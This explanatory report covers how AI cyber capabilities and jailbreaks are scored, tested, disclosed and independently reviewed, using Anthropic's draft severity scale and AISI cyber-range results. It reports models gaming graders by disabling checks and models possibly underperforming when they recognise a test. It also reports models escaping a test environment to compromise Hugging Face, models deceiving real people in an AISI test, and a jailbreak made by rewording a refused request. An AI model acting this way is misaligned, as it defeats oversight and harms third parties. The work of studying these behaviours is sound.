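Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. An attacker could run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

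Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the same flaw, Log4Shell, at different times. Two of its three entries are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it. In that case, the jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a large part of the internet, and Anthropic rates it as severe. The other entry is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

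The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, its score for breadth would be 0, which would lower the total for one of the worst software flaws in years. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level fits this case almost exactly, since its example is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

Log4Shell is an easy case because we now know when the flaw became public. An assessor in November 2021 would have had to guess whether some criminal group or intelligence agency had already found it. For a new jailbreak, assessors can check which public tools reproduce the result, but they can only estimate what secret tools can do.

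### An exercise: scoring the June finding

What follows applies the draft scale to the Amazon finding as an exercise, and is not an official score.

The technique seems to have been simple. Moussouris told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". Some manual steps followed. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended.

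- **Capability gain:** 0 if Anthropic's retest with weaker models is right. It could be as high as 4 if the workaround unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, as officials said.
- **Breadth:** above 0, because the technique exposed several vulnerabilities. How far above depends on whether it also worked for other kinds of attack, and the public evidence covers only finding flaws and one exploit.
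- **Ease of weaponization:** probably middling. Rewording a request takes no special skill, but the manual steps would slow an attacker down.
- **Discoverability:** probably high. Amazon's researchers found the technique within days of the release, and "fix this code" is something programmers type all the time.

On Anthropic's evidence, the result is CJS-0, and the last three scores don't matter. Anthropic had already described the behaviour in June as routine defensive work, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Both descriptions could be accurate, since information that is useful to attackers can also be easy to get elsewhere.

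However, a small disagreement about uplift can lead to a large disagreement about severity. If a government tester found that Fable 5 did even slightly better than the weaker models, say by needing fewer attempts, capability gain might be 1 instead of 0. The other three axes would then count, and the total could rise by several points. Anyone using the scale for a decision like the one in June should therefore ask for the comparison behind the capability score before looking at the level.

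### Who drew up the scale, and what it leaves out

The companies drafting the scale sell or host the models it will be used to judge. Anthropic first set out the four axes on June 30, in the same announcement where it argued that the Amazon finding was minor, and a scale that starts from uplift supports that argument. Starting from uplift is still reasonable for the reasons above, but a different author might have left out the rule that stops the scoring at zero.

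Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers gain from understating severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to let researchers appeal a score to an independent expert. They also want a company's leaders to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics to include those decisions.

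The weights are also a matter of judgment. Adding the scores is a sensible way to combine gain, breadth and ease if each score works roughly like a logarithm, because adding them then amounts to multiplying the underlying factors. But this works only if one point means about the same increase in danger on every axis, and Anthropic has published no evidence that it does. If it doesn't, a mildly useful trick that everyone knows could get the same total score as a secret one that could shut down a hospital.

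Other scales use different factors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores a jailbreak by how many companies' products it works on (25%), how many models it works on (15%), how many subjects it can be adapted to (30%) and how good the output is (30%). A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with output quality of 80%, gets 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95 out of 10. The formula does not account for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that makes most models reproduce a public hacking tutorial could score well on it but get CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

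The CJS scale also leaves out the setting in which people use a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak would be far more serious in the agent but would get the same level. The article describes the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that Anthropic cites as a precedent. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for its repair deadlines for federal agencies.

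The author would prefer a neutral body to own the jailbreak scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA are founding members of that project. Moving the scale to OWASP would bring in more parties, but the developers would still be among them.

The CJS scale has no level for jailbreaks outside cybersecurity, such as one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025 that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The scale's axes would need new definitions, since "widely available tools" means something different in a chemistry laboratory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to extend the work to other catastrophic risks.

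The idea has spread beyond Anthropic's partners. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's backing makes OpenAI and Google more likely to describe a jailbreak in the same terms as Anthropic, but the Forum's members still grade their own models.

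## Running tests that others can check

After assessors write down a claim and a threshold, they still have to choose how to run the test, and each choice can change the result. An outsider who doesn't know those choices can't repeat the test or tell what the score means.

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to these choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on it in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people, and it covers only part of what testers need to know about agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. In June, those were the tests officials needed most, though much of the guide's advice still applies to them.

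The Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they get the model. A reader can then compare the plan with the published report to see whether the testers dropped a test that gave an awkward result.

### Tasks

A task can't rank models if they all pass it or all fail it. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested models on a software flaw it had planted, and every model scored near the maximum. On a real flaw in a large software library, nine frontier models all scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

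Another problem is that a model may have seen the questions in training or may look up the answers during the test. When CAISI searched the records of its own evaluations, it found that models had looked up walkthroughs for hacking exercises online, which NIST calls "solution contamination".

Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their questions private. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help with cyber tests yet.

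A reader can check whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended and whether the model had internet access. If the model does much worse on new tasks of similar difficulty, it had probably memorized some of the old answers.

### Model version and safeguards

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack that testers later used on Kimi K3. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10. A score cited for "Mythos Preview" without naming the checkpoint could refer to either version.

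The company that runs the model for the testers can also affect the results, because it may limit how much text the model can take in or use a compressed copy that performs worse. A report should therefore name the exact model version and the provider.

Testers who leave safeguards on may mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests and found refusals and faulty tools among the problems. Careful testers report whether safeguards were on and count refusals separately from failures.

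### Tools, budget and effort

An agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, which lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. In Booz Allen's tests, the firm's ranking of the models no longer held after the addition of one inexpensive piece of such software.

The budget also matters, and testers usually set it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April, AISI plotted the steps each model completed against the tokens it had spent, up to 100 million. Readers can see from such a chart whether a model was still making progress when its budget ran out. AISI also disclosed that three older models had 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

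Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance by rewriting instructions, changing settings or improving tools. If testers do little of it, a capable model can look weak. AISI says it may have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't tune them for its tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The 4-to-7-month gap AISI measured between open and closed models may therefore be slightly overstated.

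A developer that wants to release a model has a reason not to test it very hard. Readers can judge the testing by looking for a list of what the testers tried and checking whether every model in a comparison got the same effort.

Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is by tuning their instructions on the same tasks they use for the final score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 40-task benchmark, that leaves only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, which makes it much less precise than a score based on all 40.

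### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. It might act more cautiously than usual or do badly on purpose. The Network asks testers to report how often a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may notice without mentioning it. Nobody can yet reliably measure that.

In tests of dangerous abilities, low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones, because a model can hide an ability but would have to cheat to fake one. If a model failed a dangerous task and often said it was being tested, an assessor shouldn't treat the failure as good evidence of safety.

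### How many attempts

Suppose a model fails a break-in task 20 times out of 20. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only success rates above about 14%. For *n* failures in a row, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
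|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When testers report how often a model succeeds, they should include a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate. The usual textbook formula works badly for small tests. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the testers were certain that the model could never succeed.

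*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for calculating confidence intervals, using a score that penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the interval. The Wilson and Jeffreys methods scored best on simulated pass/fail data.

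The first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%. If the two were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, but the scores of 3 and 6 are weak evidence that it is.

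These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which isn't always true. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that another model had made against the same target. Testers should reset the target after every attempt and say that they did.

Repeating the same tasks can make a test result look more precise than it is. If a model gets 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, always solves ten of them and never solves the other ten, its score is 50%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the assessor wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of this kind, the sample is 20 tasks, and the margin is about 22 points.

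NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", or accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. The report's statistical method estimates how much scores vary between questions. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

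Readers should also check whether a score is an average or counts any task that the model solved at least once. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on longer scenarios. Those numbers aren't comparable, because a model that solves a task in only 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

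Measuring whether an attack succeeds at least once makes sense when the attacker can retry easily without anyone noticing. If each failure sets off an alarm, the average success rate is more useful. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton made the related argument that testers should measure an agent's reliability as well as its accuracy.

### The "over 99%" figure

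Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it did not give the number of trials. Testers need about 300 trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure, to support a claim of at least 99% at 95% confidence. If Anthropic ran 200 trials and one attempt got through, it could truthfully report 99.5%, but the true rate could be below 98%.

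Even if the figure is right, a persistent attacker may still get through. If a classifier lets through 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If another lets through 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. The second classifier gives much better protection, although "over 99%" very nearly describes the first one too.

Real attempts are not fully independent. An attacker who repeats the same words may get the same refusal every time, while one who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the calculation suggests. If 1% of attempts get through and each account is banned after ten attempts, an attacker has only about a 10% chance of success per account. So the 99% figure means little without the number of trials and failures, how much the wording varied, and how many attempts a user gets.

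### Human comparison

A model's score of 10% could be impressive or poor depending on how people do on the same tasks. For this reason, the Network recommends human baselines. It says these should be statistically robust, so results from two volunteers would not be enough. Readers can judge a baseline by how many people took part, how skilled they were, and whether they had the same tools and time as the model.

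Some comparisons with people are mistaken. In December, some news outlets said that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved in five hours what took humans five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's staff spent those five months designing and building the test network. The figure doesn't measure how long a human attacker would need.

### Scoring

A program can score many cyber tasks by checking, for example, whether the model obtained a secret file. But models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which NIST calls "grader gaming". CAISI found models that crashed a server by flooding it instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and others that passed coding tests by disabling the checks.

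NIST says that reading a few transcripts may not be enough to catch cheating, because it can be rare. CAISI therefore has AI models read the transcripts and score them against a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. These AI reviewers make mistakes, so testers should compare a sample of their judgments with human ones.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. Booz Allen's report gave all nine frontier models zero on the real flaw, but the same paragraph said that Anthropic's models had spotted it and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros reflect how the models were scored rather than the result of every attempt. A reader who saw only the zeros would have concluded that no model could exploit the flaw.

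### An independent measurement of safeguards

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested the safeguards of three Anthropic models against automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports these results for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

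| Model | Attempts | Confirmed jailbreaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15,652 | 426 | 2.72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15,652 | 902 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 15,652 | 1,282 | 8.19% |

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 99%, which was for one technique, whereas Franco's requests ranged from fraud to child safety.

An automated scorer flagged possible jailbreaks, which five AI judges from different companies then reviewed. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the combination of model and attack. At the low end, a study that relied on the scorer alone could have reported about six times as many jailbreaks as the panel confirmed.

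The judges disagreed quite a lot. Four of them labeled between 58% and 67% of the reviewed answers harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20% harmful. Those four agreed with one another on 81–89% of answers, and Gemini agreed with them on 53–59%. Because Gemini labeled most answers not harmful, Franco's rule usually required all four other judges to label an answer harmful.

With this many attempts, the ordinary margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about a quarter of a percentage point. Changing the judge could matter far more, since the strictest judge found less than a third as many harmful answers as the most lenient one. Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so the results can be recounted under a different rule.

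The comparison also depends on which attempts are counted. The strongest attack succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 declined to reply much more often. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. The rate over all attempts is more useful for assessing harm, because a model that declines to reply has not helped the attacker.

Fable 5.1 may not be as much worse as its high rate makes it look, because Franco tested it months later with a different attacking model and, for one kind of attack, a different first scorer.

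About 9% of the cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. That could matter for Fable 5, because when its new classifier blocks a request, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5's own rates for exploit development were close to zero.

### The December 2026 cyber range

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no way in that its builders put there on purpose.

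OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

AISI disclosed that a technical fault had cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that attempt out gives a lower limit of 76% for the model's success rate, and counting it as a failure gives 66%. The model looks very capable either way, but readers could not have checked this if AISI had reported only "11 of 11".

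AISI also described how the test differed from a real attack, and noted in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that safeguards were off. The other conditions in the table come from Thesis9 and from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The right-hand column is partly a matter of judgment.

| Condition | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
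|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Easier than with the public version |
| Automated protection, but no security team watching or responding | Easier |
| One Windows protection off, and no software updates from September 2026 or later | Easier |
| A setup error that gave the models extra access at the start | Easier |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
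| No internet access | Probably harder |
| No human helping the model, and a limited budget | Harder |

The setup error is the most important of these. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

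The error also matters for OpenAI's safety rating. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra. That seems reasonable, but the head start makes it less certain that the model met the "start to finish" condition.

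AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for Zero Energy, where the models might have done better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner. It is less clear that the results are a floor for an attack on a real company, whose security team might notice and stop it.

The published costs are useful too. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, but an attacker shouldn't expect to match it. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so even a model with a much lower success rate could be useful to a criminal group.

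### Containment and incidents

Tests of capable agents can harm people. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reported that in a July test by AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive real people and did things the testers had not authorised. AISI published its own account on August 4.

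A test plan should say which outside systems the model can reach, who is watching it, who can stop it, and how soon the testers will tell anyone affected if something goes wrong. It should also commit the testers to publishing an account of any incident. For Zero Energy, AISI kept internet access off throughout. This also prevented the models from looking up answers, but it made the test less realistic because real attackers can use the internet.

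## Publishing results and giving outsiders access

Outsiders can judge an assessment only from what the assessors publish or let them see, which in June was very little. Two publications from November 2026 gave them more information. METR published an assessment of Anthropic after the company had removed most of the key evidence, and Anthropic published mathematical results with proofs that a computer can check.

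### What to publish

A useful assessment states the claim, the method, the raw results, the uncertainty, any dissent and who paid for it. Raw results are the number of attempts and successes on each task, plus some transcripts. A reader who gets only an average can't recalculate it under a different scoring rule.

Assessors often leave out dissent, though it can be informative. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report, and it found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR kept this review online beside a later one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections,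 so readers can still see what was wrong with Anthropic's original report.

A system card could include all six items, but its writers work for the developer and choose what goes in. Outside testers can publish separately. For example, METR's *Updates* page lists its own summaries of tests it ran before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a developer could score well and still publish little about dangerous capabilities.

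Publishing more would also help developers learn from one another. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

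### Four reasons for withholding results

| Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Attack details could help criminals | Release them later, on a date set in advance |
| Models could learn the test questions | Publish a summary and a few sample questions, then the rest when the test is retired |
| Competitors could use trade secrets | Let a reviewer read everything under seal and publish a judgment |
| The results are embarrassing | Keep a public log of every redaction and the reason for it |

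Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish the details of attacks. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But keeping a flaw secret does not remove it, and someone else may find it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix.

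A jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so a company that waits for a fix before publishing might not publish at all. Setting a publication date in advance avoids this. Anthropic's new classifier has been in place since July 1, and since then the case for keeping Amazon's report secret has been fairly weak, unless the same technique still works on other companies' models.

When a report contains trade secrets, the usual solution is to let outside reviewers read it confidentially. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted report, this time about Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026).

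A reviewer with this much access has to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and staff refer to the most sensitive models by code name. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A log of redactions can miss evidence that the developer never put in the document. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 report, but the report relied heavily on unpublished test results and an internal survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that material out. A good log would list any unpublished evidence behind a conclusion as well as the redactions.

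No developer gives embarrassment as its reason, so a developer motivated by it will log one of the other three reasons instead. The best check is for a reviewer to read the original and judge whether the stated reason fits.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

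Under the law, a company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety before publishing. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the law requires only summaries, so a company could comply without publishing how many times it ran a test. The law also would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than its threshold.

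New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to publish anything under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

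The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose much more to officials than to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Many large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they send the Commission a full report on each such model and publish a shortened version only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

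In December 2026, the public can expect a large developer to publish a framework and a summary, but has no legal right to see the underlying results. American officials are under even less pressure to publish, and have withheld the federal government's own framework for reviewing models.

### Reporting a dangerous capability

Publication should be the last step in a process that starts when someone first notices that a model can do something dangerous. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the disclosure process for software flaws to AI. In their scheme, a finder, who may be a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and computing providers. This gives the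 defenders as much time as possible to prepare before the public hears about the capability.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose a coordinator and an agency to lead the response to each kind of risk. Their proposal built partly on reporting duties in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Here is how the Amazon finding might have travelled through such a system:

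1. Amazon's researchers send one written report to Anthropic and the coordinator, with the prompts, the model's answers and the number of attempts.
2. The coordinator compares it with any reports from other companies. Officials then know whether six companies have found six problems or have all heard about the same one.
3. CAISI repeats the test on Fable 5 and on weaker models, to measure uplift.
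4. The coordinator passes the result to CISA, to the maintainers of any affected software and to other developers whose models might respond to the same wording.
5. Anthropic gets a deadline for a fix, and Amazon publishes after it.

In June, officials instead heard about the finding in phone calls, and as far as the public record shows, no independent tester had repeated the test by then.

The system would not have settled the main dispute in June, which was about how serious the capability was, because O'Brien and colleagues assume that good ways of evaluating capabilities exist or will come. A coordinator also needs a way to act within hours when a report looks truly dangerous, but the steps above could easily take a week.

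Anthropic and OpenAI used something close to coordinated disclosure in late 2026. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the government called for a faster move to newer cryptography without these weaknesses. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

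Defenders got useful advice without attackers getting the details. Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, but this matters less than it did in June, because organisations already had good reasons to switch and lose little by doing it sooner. The choice of the NSA as coordinator is more awkward because an intelligence agency could gain from a weakness that stays unfixed, although in this case the NSA publicly advised organisations to switch immediately.

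### What different kinds of access reveal

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How well the public version's safeguards hold | What the model can do without them |
| Model without safeguards | The most that testers can get the model to do | How likely misuse of the public version is |
| Unredacted documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | Anything the developer didn't write down |
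| Internal data, tools and staff | Unreleased models, the quality of internal monitoring, the pace of research | Whatever the developer chooses not to show |

A large advantage of evaluating a model through its public interface alone is that others can repeat the work. Franco measured jailbreaks this way. Deeper access lets an evaluator see more, but everyone else then has to rely more on the evaluator's word.

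Outsiders with access to a company's internal systems can find problems that testing its public models cannot reveal. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI, also with several findings.

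For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

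Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks. The article also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even an evaluator who spends months inside a company can produce a judgment that nobody else can reproduce.

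### Payment, selection and control over the text

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent. Any free tokens METR gets from AI companies are worth money, since tokens are the main thing those companies sell. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the money was meant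 for METR from the start. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees.

METR's published work suggests that it does more than approve what Anthropic sends it. In May it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's public account of how fast its research was moving. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR can return only with the company's permission, whereas a bank cannot turn away its government supervisor.

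That dependence has already affected what METR writes. In the four-company report, METR says working relationships influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

The same agreements let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. Future agreements could let companies withdraw but require the evaluator to disclose any withdrawal.

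Contracts also determine how much control a company has over the published text. The four companies could redact non-public information but could not block the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, because they know it exists. Readers have reason to be suspicious of any outside review that doesn't state near the top what rights the company had over the text and whether it used them.

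The developer normally also chooses its evaluator, and could favour a lenient one. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them. Cotra proposes publishing enough evidence for others to judge which evaluators are good.

Researchers without a contract can look much like attackers when they send a model thousands of harmful requests to test its safeguards, and the developer may ban their accounts or threaten to sue. Hall and colleagues note that AI researchers remain at risk because companies' policies are unclear and inconsistent. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find, would reduce that risk. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to adopt clear policies for such reports, modelled on those for software flaws. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers.

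### Federal research centres as assessors

*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, includes a proposal to stop developers from funding federal assessments or making choices about them. The NSA currently helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The proposal would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit institutions that work mainly for the government. It names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

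A developer would volunteer a model, and the Defense Department would assign it to a centre. The centre would test it in a secure, isolated environment, keep full logs and code versions, and send the department a classified report stating whether the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined" on each standard. The NSA director would still make the final decision. FAS suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, which is about as much as METR recently raised.

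The "undetermined" option is a good idea because officials in a hurry tend to want a yes or no. Contracts limit these centres' outside work, so developers cannot win their favour with paid work. A technical record written outside the NSA would make it harder for the agency to apply its threshold differently to different companies.

The centres would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four, and the NSA is part of that department. Anthropic, which the department has declared a supply-chain risk, might reasonably want an assessor with a different sponsor. FAS compares its plan with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, where outside assessors test a service and an agency official decides. FedRAMP is a fair precedent for separating the test from the decision, but not much of one for independence, because cloud companies hire and pay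 their own assessors.

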